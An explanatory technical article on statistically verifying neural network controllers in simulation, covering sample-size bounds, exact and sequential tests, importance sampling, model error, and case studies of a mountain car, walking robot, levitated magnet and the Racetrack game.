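# Statistical verification of neural network controllers in simulated vehicles, aircraft and robots

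## What is simulated, what is checked and what the confidence means

Statistical verification of a neural network controller checks the software that controls a machine by running it many times in a simulator. The controller is a network that picks an action, such as a steering angle or a climb rate, from the machine's current state or sensor reading. Engineers train such networks from examples or by trial and error, so nobody has written down the rules they follow, and it is hard to predict the machine's behaviour from the network's weights. Engineers can still choose random starting positions and disturbances, simulate the machine with the network in control, and count the runs that break a stated requirement. They can then use the count to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. The general method is called statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024)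 write in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that its inventors wanted to analyse probabilistic models with too many states to enumerate, and that users have since applied it to hardware, biology and cybersecurity.

### The closed loop and the requirement

A car that has to hold its lane on a windy road is enough to show the parts. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and let one line describe its motion:

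y(t+1) = y(t) + π(y(t)) + w(t)

Here π is the network, which takes the offset and returns a steering correction, and w(t) is a random sideways push from wind and road surface. A run starts at a random offset between −0.5 and 0.5 metres and lasts 100 steps. Each correction changes the next offset, which becomes the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that most research on checking networks instead concerns single calls, such as labelling one image. In a closed loop, a correction that is slightly wrong at every step may be harmless or may carry the car off the road, and finding out which requires following the whole run.

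Larger simulators have the same structure, but chance can enter at more points. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a general form in which a disturbance at each step can affect the sensor reading, the controller's action and the movement to the next state. Once the network's weights are fixed, only chance determines how a run goes. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) describes fixing the weights as turning a decision problem with open choices into a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one.

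The requirement, or specification, has to be precise enough for a program to decide whether a run meets it. For the car, it might be that the offset never exceeds 1.5 metres during the run. Many engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. In this notation the car's requirement is □[0,100](|y| ≤ 1.5), where the box means "at every moment". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aircraft example, in which the horizontal separation must never be under 500 feet while the vertical separation is under 100 feet. A program can also use the formula to compute a robustness value, which measures how far a run was from the limit and on which side. For the car, this is the smallest value of 1.5 − |y| during the run. It is 0.1 if the closest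 the car came to the limit was ten centimetres, and −0.2 if the car went twenty centimetres past it. The counting below uses only the sign of this value. A run with a negative value is a counterexample, which the engineer can replay to see what went wrong.

Write p for the failure probability, the chance that a random run breaks the specification. If n runs are independent, come from the same distribution and use the same network, the number of failures K follows the binomial distribution:

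P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The size of the network, the length of the run and the complexity of the road affect this formula only through p, though they also affect how long each run takes to compute. A controller with ten million weights therefore needs no more runs than one with a hundred to support the same statement about p. The formula applies only if the network stays the same across runs. An engineer who retrains it after seeing failures has a new controller with a new p, and has to draw new runs.

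### Why sample instead of proving

The method counts only passes and failures, so the simulator only has to give the network an input and read its output. Gros and colleagues write that the networks "merely need to be called not analyzed". Mazouni and colleagues point out that the engineer does need an executable model of the task.

Formal verification instead works from the equations of the network and the simulated machine, and aims to prove that no permitted start or disturbance leads to a failure. Such a proof is stronger than any count of simulated runs, but it is hard to obtain for a loop because the bounds can loosen at every step. In the car example, suppose that there is no wind and the network has learned to steer halfway back to the centre, so that π(y) = −0.5y. The offset then halves at every step. A simple verifier that bounds each quantity separately starts with an offset between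 −0.5 and 0.5 and a correction between −0.25 and 0.25. It adds the two ranges and gets a new offset between −0.75 and 0.75, because it ignores the fact that the correction always opposes the offset. After three steps the bound reaches 1.69 metres, which is beyond the edge of the lane, so the proof fails even though the car always moves closer to the centre. Better verifiers keep more of the connection between offset and correction, but they need more computation as the number of neurons and steps grows.

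*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of this kind of analysis at networks with hundreds of neurons, because the computed sets of reachable states become too loose beyond that. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) reports the same problem as the number of state dimensions grows, even with the strongest tools. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present an algorithm that preserves correlations across time steps and report significant improvements over earlier solvers. They still call scalability the central obstacle, because solvers that split the problem into cases do not scale to large networks and solvers that pass bounds forward lose too much precision.

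Sampling avoids this computation, which is why *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) calls it computationally lightweight, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A proof rules out failure from every starting state in the region it covers, while sampling leaves open that a small share of runs may fail and does not show where in the region those runs start.

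### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose first that the engineer wants to estimate p to within an error bound ε, and wants the chance of missing by more than that to be at most δ. Let p̂ be the observed share of failures. A bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

and setting the right-hand side to δ or less gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the numerator is ln 40 = 3.689, the denominator is 0.0002, and n is 18,445. Halving ε multiplies this by four. Confidence is much cheaper: lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number only to 26,492. That matters when a study makes many claims at once, for instance one for each of a thousand starting points. To hold the chance of any false claim among the thousand to 5%, it is enough to divide δ by a thousand, which takes about 53,000 runs per point, less than three times as many as before.

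The second calculation applies when every run passes. If p were larger than ε, the chance of n passes in a row would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ. Requiring (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

which for ε = δ = 0.01 is 458.2, so 459 runs. The two values of 0.01 mean different things. One is about the controller: it fails in at most 1% of runs. The other is about the procedure. If a hundred teams each tested a controller that fails slightly more often than that, about one of them would see 459 clean runs and make a false claim. It does not follow that a particular controller is 99% likely to be safe; a statement of that form needs a prior estimate of p, which Corso and colleagues discuss as the Bayesian alternative. For the case with no failures they themselves give a general inequality of the Okamoto type, and with the same two values it leads to 26,492 runs, more than fifty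 times as many, because it makes no use of the fact that the count was zero.

One failure in 459 runs raises the 99% upper limit on p from 1% to about 1.4%. An engineer who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a limit of 1% has to plan for 662 runs from the beginning.

For small counts in general the standard tool is the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of only δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which k or more would have that chance. In terms of quantiles of the Beta distribution, which most statistical software supplies, the interval for k failures in n runs is

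[ B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1), B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k) ]

If 3 of 1,000 runs fail and δ = 0.05, the estimated failure rate is 0.3%, and the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. Okamoto's bound allows an error of 4.3 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to be useful for a rate this small. The textbook formula based on the normal curve gives −0.04% to 0.64%. That range includes impossible negative values, and its upper limit is too low, which is a safety problem because it understates how high the failure rate could be.

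Budde and colleagues call that textbook interval unsound because, for some values of p, it excludes p more often than its stated confidence allows. They recommend Clopper–Pearson, which needs at most 9,701 runs for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, compared with 18,445 for Okamoto's bound. Of the eight tools they surveyed that accept a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, which is a reason to check which formula produced a published figure. Even with a sound formula, the stated confidence no longer holds if the engineer recomputes an ordinary interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough.

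### Rare failures and weighted runs

For rare failures, error should be measured relative to the failure probability p, because an error of one percentage point is small when p is 20% but is 100 times p when p is 0.01%. The standard deviation of p̂ divided by p is √((1 − p)/(np)), or roughly 1/√(np) when p is small, so the relative error depends on np, the expected number of failures. A relative error of 1% requires about 10,000 expected failures. At p = 0.001 that means ten million runs, the figure given in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). For probabilities near 10⁻⁹, Delecki and colleagues put the number of runs in the billions. This is consistent with the formula for a clean record, which requires 4.6 billion runs without a failure to claim p ≤ 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence.

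Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed. The engineer draws disturbances from a distribution q, in which dangerous conditions are more common than in the intended distribution d, and corrects for the change by weighting each run τ by d(τ)/q(τ), its likelihood under d divided by its likelihood under q. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by n. It is unbiased if q gives some chance to every failure that is possible under d, because a run that occurs with frequency q(τ) has weight d(τ)/q(τ), and the product of the two is d(τ). If the engineer simulates only gusts from the left, weighting cannot account for the failures that gusts from the right would cause.

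Delecki and colleagues show that for a closed loop the weight is a product over the time steps:

w(τ) = ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state. The terms for the network and for the machine's dynamics are the same above and below the line and drop out, so weighting, like plain counting, requires no access to the network's equations.

In a version of the car example with gusts, a run lasts 20 steps, a gust hits at each step with probability 1%, and the car leaves its lane exactly when three or more gusts hit. About one run in 1,000 then fails. If the engineer raises the gust probability in the simulator to 10%, about one run in three fails. Each step with a gust multiplies the run's weight by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so a failed run with three gusts counts as 0.1³ × 1.1¹⁷ ≈ 0.005 of a failure. Estimating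 the failure probability p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs with plain counting and about 385 with weighting.

Making gusts more frequent helps only up to a point. With a gust at every second step on average, nearly all runs fail, but most of them contain about ten gusts, which almost never happens under the intended distribution, so they carry almost no weight. The estimate then depends mostly on the rare runs with exactly three gusts, each with a weight of 0.88, and the saving over plain counting falls to about 15%. Corso and colleagues describe large weights as the sign of a badly chosen q. A sum of weights is not a binomial count, so the intervals of the previous part do not apply to it, and its uncertainty has to be estimated from the spread of the weights.

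### Sampling error and model error

Every calculation so far concerns the distance between p̂ and the failure probability in the simulator. What a designer or regulator wants to know is the failure probability of the real machine, and the total error has two parts:

|p̂ − p_real| ≤ |p̂ − p_sim| + |p_sim − p_real|

The first term on the right is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The confidence level applies only to this term. The second term is model error, which comes from wrong physics in the simulator or a wrong distribution of starting states and disturbances. It does not depend on n, and estimating its size requires evidence from outside the simulator.

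The distribution is itself a model. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls it the operational likelihood model, and Delecki and colleagues write that engineers typically design it from real-world data or expert knowledge. Small mistakes in it can have large effects on the estimated probability of rare failures. If gusts on the real road hit at 2% of steps instead of 1%, the car in the last example fails in 0.71% of runs instead of 0.10%, and even a billion runs at the wrong setting would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. With weighted runs, the engineer can recompute the weights for another gust rate without simulating again, but this cannot show which rate is true.

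Gros and colleagues tested this dependence on a network that drives a simulated car around a track. Each steering action fails with a fixed probability, to imitate a slippery road. They trained the network with that probability at 20%, then ran the same network at 50%. At 50%, its chance of reaching the goal matched the best achievable value only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere. The analyses at 20% and 50% both had an error bound of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

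## A sequential check of a mountain car, a walking robot and a levitated magnet

The calculations in the previous section assume that the engineer fixes the number of runs before starting. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead use the results to decide when to stop. Their program simulates a batch of runs, checks whether the evidence is strong enough for a verdict, and simulates more if it is not. They tried it on three neural network controllers in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and their control systems. Easy questions needed only a few runs, but checking after every batch weakens the stated confidence.

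### The three systems and their requirements

The mountain car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A car in a valley must reach the top of the hill on its right, at x = 0.6. With the constants in the paper, the motor can accelerate the car by at most 1 unit while the slope pulls it back by up to 1.96, so the car must reach the steepest stretch with enough speed to get up it. The controller is a neural network with one layer of 25 neurons and one of 15. Zarei and colleagues trained it with a reward of 100 for reaching the top and small penalties for motor force and distance from the goal.

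Each run starts at a random position (normal distribution, mean −0.3, standard deviation 0.42) and a random velocity (mean 0, standard deviation 0.46), both kept within the model's limits. Nothing is random after that, so the start alone decides whether the car succeeds. The requirement is that the car reaches the top within T seconds, with a probability above some threshold:

Pr( ◇[0,T](x > 0.6) ) > 1 − ε

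The diamond means "at some moment". Zarei and colleagues tried time limits of 4, 7 and 10 seconds and thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

The walking robot has a torso and two legs. Its network reads 29 values and sets six joint torques through two layers of 400 neurons, which comes to about 175,000 weights. The controller comes from a Simulink toolbox. According to Zarei and colleagues, the 400-neuron layers put it beyond the formal verifiers of the time. Chance enters through the starting position and velocity of the feet. Within five seconds the robot has to walk further than a distance d, and throughout that time it must not drift sideways by more than 0.5, drop below a height of 0.1, or roll, pitch or turn by more than 45 degrees:

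Pr( ◇[0,5](x > d) ∧ □[0,5](|y| ≤ 0.5 ∧ z ≥ 0.1 ∧ |roll|, |pitch|, |yaw| ≤ π/4) ) > 1 − ε

In the third system, a network with seven hidden layers of five neurons controls the current in an electromagnet so that a magnet floats at a requested height. The randomness comes from the requested height, which changes in steps of random size. The integral absolute error (IAE) is the absolute gap between requested and actual height, added up over time. It must stay below a limit e for five seconds with probability greater than 1 − ε, written Pr( □[0,5](IAE < e) ) > 1 − ε. Because the IAE never decreases, checking it at the end of the run is enough.

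### How the algorithm reaches a verdict

The algorithm comes from an earlier paper by the same group, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Let s be the true probability that a run meets the requirement, and c the threshold. After n runs with m passes, the algorithm works as follows:

1. If m/n is below c, the provisional verdict is "s is below c". If m/n is above c, it is "s is above c".
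2. The program computes a level L, the chance that a system with success probability exactly c would give a result at least this far out on the same side. For a verdict of "below", L is the binomial probability of m or fewer passes in n runs. For "above", it is the probability of m or more.
3. If L is at most δ, the program stops and returns the verdict. Otherwise it simulates another batch and starts again.

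Zarei and colleagues write L in terms of the Beta distribution, as in the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the number is the same. If c is 0.9 and the first two runs fail, L is 0.1² = 0.01, and the program can already return "below 0.9" with a stated confidence of 99%. The opposite verdict takes many more runs. If every run passes, L is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 after 29 runs and below 0.01 after 44.

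For each combination of requirement, threshold and δ (0.01 or 0.05), Zarei and colleagues executed the algorithm 100 times on a desktop computer. For the car and the robot, an execution used between 2 and 160 runs on average and took at most 0.55 seconds. Checking the magnet took longer, and its hardest setting needed 330 runs and 55 seconds. The paper also reports each setting's accuracy, the share of the 100 executions that returned the majority result.

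### What the answers mean

These are the answers for the car at δ = 0.01, with the average number of runs:

| Time limit | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | True, 34 runs | True, 8.9 runs | True, 3.5 runs |
| 7 s | False, 120 runs | True, 35 runs | True, 5.4 runs |
| 10 s | False, 6.6 runs | False, 24 runs | True, 160 runs |

"True" cannot mean that s is above the threshold, even though that is what the requirement asks. If it did, the answers for 7 seconds would put s both below 0.3 and above 0.6. The algorithm would also have concluded that s is above 0.9 from 3.5 runs, when it needs at least 44 to do so.

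The answers are consistent if "True" means that s is below the threshold, which matches the claim as written in the algorithm. Under that reading, the probability of reaching the top rises with the time limit, as it must. It is below 0.3 within 4 seconds, between 0.3 and 0.6 within 7 seconds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 within 10 seconds.

This conflicts with the text of the paper. Zarei and colleagues write that the requirement holds for 10 seconds and fails for 7, and conclude that the time limit at which 90% of runs succeed is between 7 and 10 seconds. On the consistent reading, that limit is longer than 10 seconds, so the car fails to reach the top within 10 seconds from more than one start in ten.

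For the robot, again at δ = 0.01, the answers are:

| Distance d | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | False, 74 runs | True, 42 runs | True, 13 runs |
| 3.0 | False, 11 runs | False, 140 runs | True, 160 runs |

In the paper, the column with the values 0.02, 0.12 and 0.20 is headed 1 − ε, but the text lists the same numbers as values of ε. Using them as thresholds leads to impossible results. If "True" means "above", the robot's probability of success for the shorter distance is both below 0.02 and above 0.12. If it means "below", the robot is more likely to walk 3.0 than 2.4, although it must pass 2.4 to reach 3.0. If the column holds ε, the thresholds are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.80, and "True" can mean that the requirement holds. The robot's probability of success is then between 0.88 and 0.98 for the shorter distance and between 0.80 and 0.88 for the longer one.

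Even on this reading, some of the run counts are too low. To conclude that s is above 0.80 at δ = 0.01, the algorithm needs at least 21 runs, but the reported average is 13. Thirteen passes in thirteen runs give L = 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, which is still above δ. At δ = 0.05 and d = 2.4, one reported average is 6.7 runs where the minimum is 14, and another is 21 where the minimum is 24. So the published algorithm cannot have produced both these answers and these run counts at these thresholds. Zarei and colleagues say their models and code are available, so rerunning them could show where the mistake is. Until then, the ranges for the robot are much less certain than those for the car.

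For the magnet, "True" again has to mean "below". The error stays under 1.05 with probability less than 0.5 and under 1.10 with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so the median error lies between 1.05 and 1.10. In the text, Zarei and colleagues write that the error stays under 1.05 with probability 0.5 but does not stay under 1.10 with the same probability. These claims cannot both be true, since every run that stays under 1.05 also stays under 1.10.

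The study was done to try out the method, and it reports no resulting change to any of the three controllers.

### Why repeated checks weaken the confidence

The algorithm always stops, but when s is very close to c, its verdict can be wrong almost half the time. This contradicts the theorem, which Wang and colleagues state and Zarei and colleagues repeat, that the algorithm stops with probability 1 and returns the correct verdict with probability at least 1 − δ whenever s differs from c.

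Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014), in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, describe such tests as random walks. After n runs, the walk's position is m − cn, the number of passes minus the number expected at the threshold. If s equals c, the walk has no trend. The level L falls below δ once the walk is far enough from zero, and that distance grows roughly in proportion to √n. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the size of random fluctuations, implies that a walk without a trend eventually crosses any boundary of this kind. The algorithm therefore stops and gives a verdict even when s equals c and neither verdict is true. With c = 0.5, it returns "above" and "below" equally often.

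Now let s be one millionth below 0.5. The walk trends slightly downward, but the trend only becomes noticeable after an enormous number of runs, and the algorithm nearly always stops long before that. It still answers "above" in almost half of all executions, which is now wrong. For other thresholds, the two verdicts may not be equally likely at s = c, but their probabilities add up to one, so the error probability approaches a value of at least one half as s approaches c from at least one side.

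The error soon exceeds the stated limit. With c = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a check after every run, the program stops if the first five runs all pass (L = 3.1%) or if seven of the first eight pass (L = 3.5%). If s is just below 0.5, the chance that the program has stopped with the wrong verdict is 5.1% after eight runs and 10.5% after 21, and it keeps growing with more runs.

The proof by Wang and colleagues assumes that, if the algorithm stops at a particular run, its verdict is correct with probability above 1 − δ. In the example, the algorithm stops at the fifth run if all five runs pass or all five fail. With s just below 0.5, these two outcomes are almost equally likely, so a verdict at the fifth run is right only about half the time. The binomial calculation is valid when the number of runs is chosen beforehand, but here the number depends on the results.

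In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found the same mistake in the correctness proofs of several other algorithms for estimating probabilities in systems where some decisions are still open. They also proved that if the true probability is 0.5 and δ is small enough, a Clopper–Pearson interval recomputed after every run, without end, will eventually exclude the true value with probability 1. The mistake is also common in software. Among the tools that Budde and colleagues surveyed, ten sample until they reach a requested precision, and only two of those used a sound method by default.

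Zarei and colleagues observed accuracies much better than one half. Accuracy fell short of the stated confidence in only two settings, one for the car (98% instead of 99%) and one for the magnet (92% instead of 95%). Both needed more than 100 runs on average, which suggests that s was close to the threshold, where the error should be largest. Zarei and colleagues attribute the shortfall for the car to the small number of executions. Chance could also explain the magnet result, since a procedure with an error rate of exactly 5% would make eight or more errors in 100 executions about 13% of the time. In most other settings s was far from the threshold, so the good accuracies there do not test the theorem where it fails.

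The majority verdict could also be wrong. In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues instead compared the verdicts with separate estimates, such as one based on 100,000 pairs of simulations of an engine control system. Still, the majority verdicts are well supported. If s for the magnet were below 0.5, each execution would return "above" less than half the time, and the probability of 92 such results in 100 would be below 10⁻¹⁸. An engineer who executes the algorithm once, as intended, does not have the support of repeated results.

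The 100 executions for the hardest car setting used about 16,000 runs in total. A fixed plan of 9,701 runs would have been enough to estimate the probability of success itself to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and would take about 12 seconds at the reported speed.

### Methods that allow for repeated checks

Reijsbergen and colleagues point out that when s is very close to c, every test must either return wrong verdicts too often, return no verdict, or need an extremely large number of runs. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the standard method, the engineer chooses a margin around c, called the indifference region, and the error guarantee applies only if s lies outside it. Wang and colleagues designed their algorithm so that nobody would have to choose this margin, but without it s can be arbitrarily close to c, and the guarantee fails.

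Another solution is to sample in two steps. Budde and colleagues describe schemes that use part of δ for a rough estimate and the rest for the final result. After the rough estimate, the schemes calculate how many more runs are needed, and this number stays fixed once those runs start.

An engineer who wants to check more often can divide δ among the checks, as for the thousand starting points in the previous section, but the shares need not be equal. With δ = 5%, they could be 3.0%, 0.76%, 0.34% and so on, in inverse proportion to the square of the check's number. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the checks are equally spaced and the share halves each time, the confidence interval never shrinks to zero, because the required confidence rises as fast as the data accumulate. Checking after 100, 200, 400 and 800 runs, with the more slowly decreasing shares above, avoids this.

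Another option is to use one stricter level at every check. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) gives such a rule based on Clopper–Pearson intervals. The rule also appears in a 2010 paper by the statistician Jesse Frey. Budde and colleagues warn that the right level is very hard to compute when checking after every run, even for a few hundred runs.

Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the engineer looks. One version tests every candidate value q for the success probability. Before each run, the program predicts the chance of a pass from the earlier runs. After the run, it divides the probability that it had predicted for the observed outcome by the probability of that outcome under q, and multiplies the results over all runs:

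M(q) = ∏ᵢ (predicted probability of outcome i) / (probability of outcome i under q)

If q is the true value, the expected value of M stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The program can therefore discard every q for which M reaches 1/δ and return a verdict once all the remaining values are on one side of c.

Suppose the program predicts a pass with probability (m + 1)/(n + 2) after m passes in n runs. After k passes in a row, M(0.5) is 2ᵏ/(k + 1), which is 16 for seven passes and about 28 for eight. With δ = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the program needs eight straight passes to reach the verdict "above 0.5". The algorithm of Wang and colleagues needs five.

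## How often a neural driver crashes on Racetrack

Zarei and colleagues tested each controller over all its starting states together. Their result could show that the mountain car fails from more than one start in ten, but not which starts those are. An engineer can find out by estimating the failure probability separately for each starting position. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues did this in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) for neural networks that drive a car in a simple game called Racetrack, and Gros and colleagues published a longer version in 2022. The game is small enough for a computer to work out the best possible driving, so they could also measure how far a network fell short of it.

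### The rules of the game

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. Players draw a track on squared paper, with a start line, a goal line and walls, and try to reach the goal in as few moves as possible without hitting a wall. In the computer version, the car has a position (x, y), which is a cell of the grid, and a velocity (dₓ, d_y) in whole cells per step. At each step the driver chooses an acceleration (aₓ, a_y), where each part is −1, 0 or 1, so there are nine choices. The car first changes its velocity and then moves:

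d′ = d + a, (x′, y′) = (x, y) + d′

To imitate a slippery road, each acceleration fails with probability 20%. The car then keeps its old velocity for that step.

The car can cross several cells in one move, so the program has to check the cells in between. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in “Deep Statistical Model Checking”*, divide the move into as many equal parts as the larger of the horizontal and vertical speeds, |dₓ| and |d_y|, and round each point to the nearest cell. The car crashes if one of these cells is a wall or if the move ends outside the grid, and it arrives if one of them is a goal cell. Earlier versions of the game always set the number of parts to the horizontal speed. When a car moved one column and four rows, they checked only the first and last cells, so the car could jump over a wall three cells thick.

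Suppose the car is at rest at (4, 10), with a wall cell at (9, 10) and the rest of the track open.

1. The driver chooses (1, 0). If the acceleration works, the velocity becomes (1, 0) and the car moves to (5, 10).
2. The driver chooses (1, 0) again. If it works, the velocity becomes (2, 0) and the car moves to (7, 10).
3. The driver chooses (1, 1) to steer around the wall. If it works, the velocity becomes (3, 1) and the car ends at (10, 11). The points in between have heights of 10.33 and 10.67, which round to the cells (8, 10) and (9, 11), so the car gets past. If it fails, the car continues at (2, 0), crosses (8, 10) and hits the wall at (9, 10).

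The chance that the first two accelerations work and the third fails is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. By the third move, the driver faced a 20% risk of crashing whatever it chose, because a failed acceleration would take the car into the wall. The mistake was to speed up at (5, 10). A driver who chose (0, 1) there would leave the row at once if the acceleration worked. If it failed, the car would roll only one cell closer to the wall, and the driver could try again at (6, 10), (7, 10) and (8, 10). The car would crash only if all four accelerations failed, a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

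Gros and colleagues used three maps that Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced in 1995 to test planning algorithms. Barto-small has a left turn just before the goal. Barto-big is a 30-by-33 grid with several curves. Ring has two routes to the goal.

### How the network turns choices into chances

The rules alone do not determine how often the car crashes, because that depends on the driver. Mathematicians call such a system a Markov decision process. It consists of four parts, ⟨S, A, T, s₀⟩:

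- S is a finite set of states. In Racetrack, a state contains the position, the velocity, and two markers for whether the car has crashed or arrived.
- A is a finite set of actions, here the nine accelerations. Some actions may be unavailable in some states, and A(s) stands for those available in state s.
- T gives the probability of each next state for every state and available action. For a car at (5, 10) with velocity (1, 0) and the action (1, 0), T gives 80% to position (7, 10) with velocity (2, 0), and 20% to position (6, 10) with velocity (1, 0).
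- s₀ is the state in which a run starts.

Gros and colleagues treat the network as an action oracle, a function π that returns one action for each state. A run then goes as follows:

1. The simulator gives the network the current state s and reads its action π(s).
2. If the action is available in s, the simulator draws the next state at random with the probabilities in T.
3. If the action is unavailable, the simulator moves to an extra state called "stalled" and remains there.
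4. The simulator repeats these steps until the car arrives, crashes or stalls, or until the run reaches a maximum length.

The network determines every action, which turns the decision process into a Markov chain, so the engineer can count runs as in the first section.

The stalled state is necessary because the network scores every action and can give the highest score to one that the rules forbid. The simulator could instead take the highest-scoring permitted action, but Gros and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to measure the network's quality, and choosing a forbidden action is a fault in the network. This should rarely happen in Racetrack, since the model provides a transition for each of the nine accelerations while the car is driving.

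They wrote the model in JANI, a file format that many probabilistic model checkers can read. One component updates the velocity and sends the start and end of each move to a second component, which checks the cells along the move and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". The files for different maps differ only in the array that stores the track. Mazouni and colleagues list an executable model as a requirement of the method. Here, the same file also works with two programs of the Modest Toolset: modes, which samples runs, and mcsta, which calculates the best possible result from every state. The network and the perfect driver therefore follow the same rules.

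### What the network learned to maximise

The network receives 15 numbers: four for the car's position and velocity, eight for the distance to the nearest wall in each of eight directions, two for the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, and one for the sum of those two distances. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs, one for each acceleration, for a total of 5,769 weights and biases. Gros and colleagues trained a separate network for each map, starting training runs at rest from random places on the track.

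The driver learned through deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. For each action, the network estimates the total future reward if the driver takes that action now and the highest-scoring action at every later step. Reaching the goal added 100 points, and a crash subtracted between 20 and 50. A discount factor of 0.99 reduced the value of later rewards, so reaching the goal on step n was worth 100 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ points.

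Gros and colleagues chose these numbers because training worked well with them. With larger penalties, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they tended to crash quickly. If a driver reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes for a penalty of c, it can expect 100p − c(1 − p) points before discounting, while a parked car gets zero. Driving is therefore better than standing still only if p is above c/(100 + c), which is 1/3 for c = 50 and 4/5 for c = 400. Early in training, a network rarely reaches the goal, so a large penalty makes standing still the better choice.

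The network with the highest reward may not be the one that crashes least. Suppose a fast route takes 20 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, a slow route takes 40 steps and succeeds 99% of the time, and crashes happen on the last step. With a crash penalty of 20, the fast route is worth (90 − 2) × 0.99¹⁹ = 72.7 points and the slow one (99 − 0.2) × 0.99³⁹ = 66.8. With a penalty of 50, the fast route is still worth more, at 70.2 points to 66.6. Training therefore favours the route with ten times the crash probability, so an engineer who cares about crashes has to measure them directly.

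### Crash and arrival probabilities by map

Gros and colleagues checked two properties. The first, ◇crashed, means that the car crashes at some point. The second, ¬crashed U goal, means that the car reaches the goal without crashing first. They estimated the probability of each with the car starting at rest from every cell of the track, with an error bound ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence. Runs could last up to 10,000 steps. They then coloured each cell by its estimate to make a heat map of the track.

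The two properties are not opposites. A car that starts at rest and never accelerates cannot crash, so a parked car has a perfect crash record. Three probabilities add up to one:

P(crash) + P(goal) + P(neither) = 1

On Barto-small, crash probabilities are mostly below 10%, but higher in the left turn before the goal. On Ring, they are above 50% on significant parts of the map. The risk generally rises with distance from the goal, as expected, since a longer drive gives more opportunities to crash.

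The published accounts disagree about Barto-big. Gros and colleagues group it with Ring, as a map with crash probabilities above 50% on significant parts. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, the doctoral thesis of one of those researchers (Klauck, 2022), gives crash probabilities mostly below 10% on Barto-big and calls the network there relatively safe. Its figure for Ring is also lower, above 25% on significant parts. The thesis explains that from many cells in the first half of Barto-big, the car neither crashes nor reaches the goal, because the network has learned to stop or drive in circles there. On Barto-small and Ring, by contrast, nearly every run ends in a crash or at the goal, so the heat maps for crashing and for reaching the goal contain the same information.

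If Klauck's account is right, a driver that often fails to finish would have passed a test that checked only for crashes. Testing the arrival property exposes this fault, because a car that stops or circles does not satisfy it.

Klauck also tested a hand-written controller, which accelerates towards the nearest goal cell as long as it can still stop before hitting a wall. On large parts of the maps, its chance of reaching the goal is only moderately lower than the network's, but it does clearly worse near the start of Ring and in the first half of Barto-big. Klauck explains that the hand-written controller drives very close to walls that block the direct route, while the networks learned to stay far enough away to allow for failed accelerations.

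Neither controller is close to reliable enough for a real vehicle. Klauck notes that critical software often needs much lower error rates, and that the aim was to demonstrate the method rather than to train the best possible driver.

### Comparison with the best possible driver

A crash probability of 30% could mean that the network drives badly or that the road is too slippery for anyone. To tell these apart, Gros and colleagues used mcsta to calculate the highest probability of reaching the goal that any driver could achieve. The program assigns a value V to each state, with V = 1 for arrival and V = 0 for a crash. It then repeatedly updates all the others:

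V(s) = max over a in A(s) of Σ T(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)

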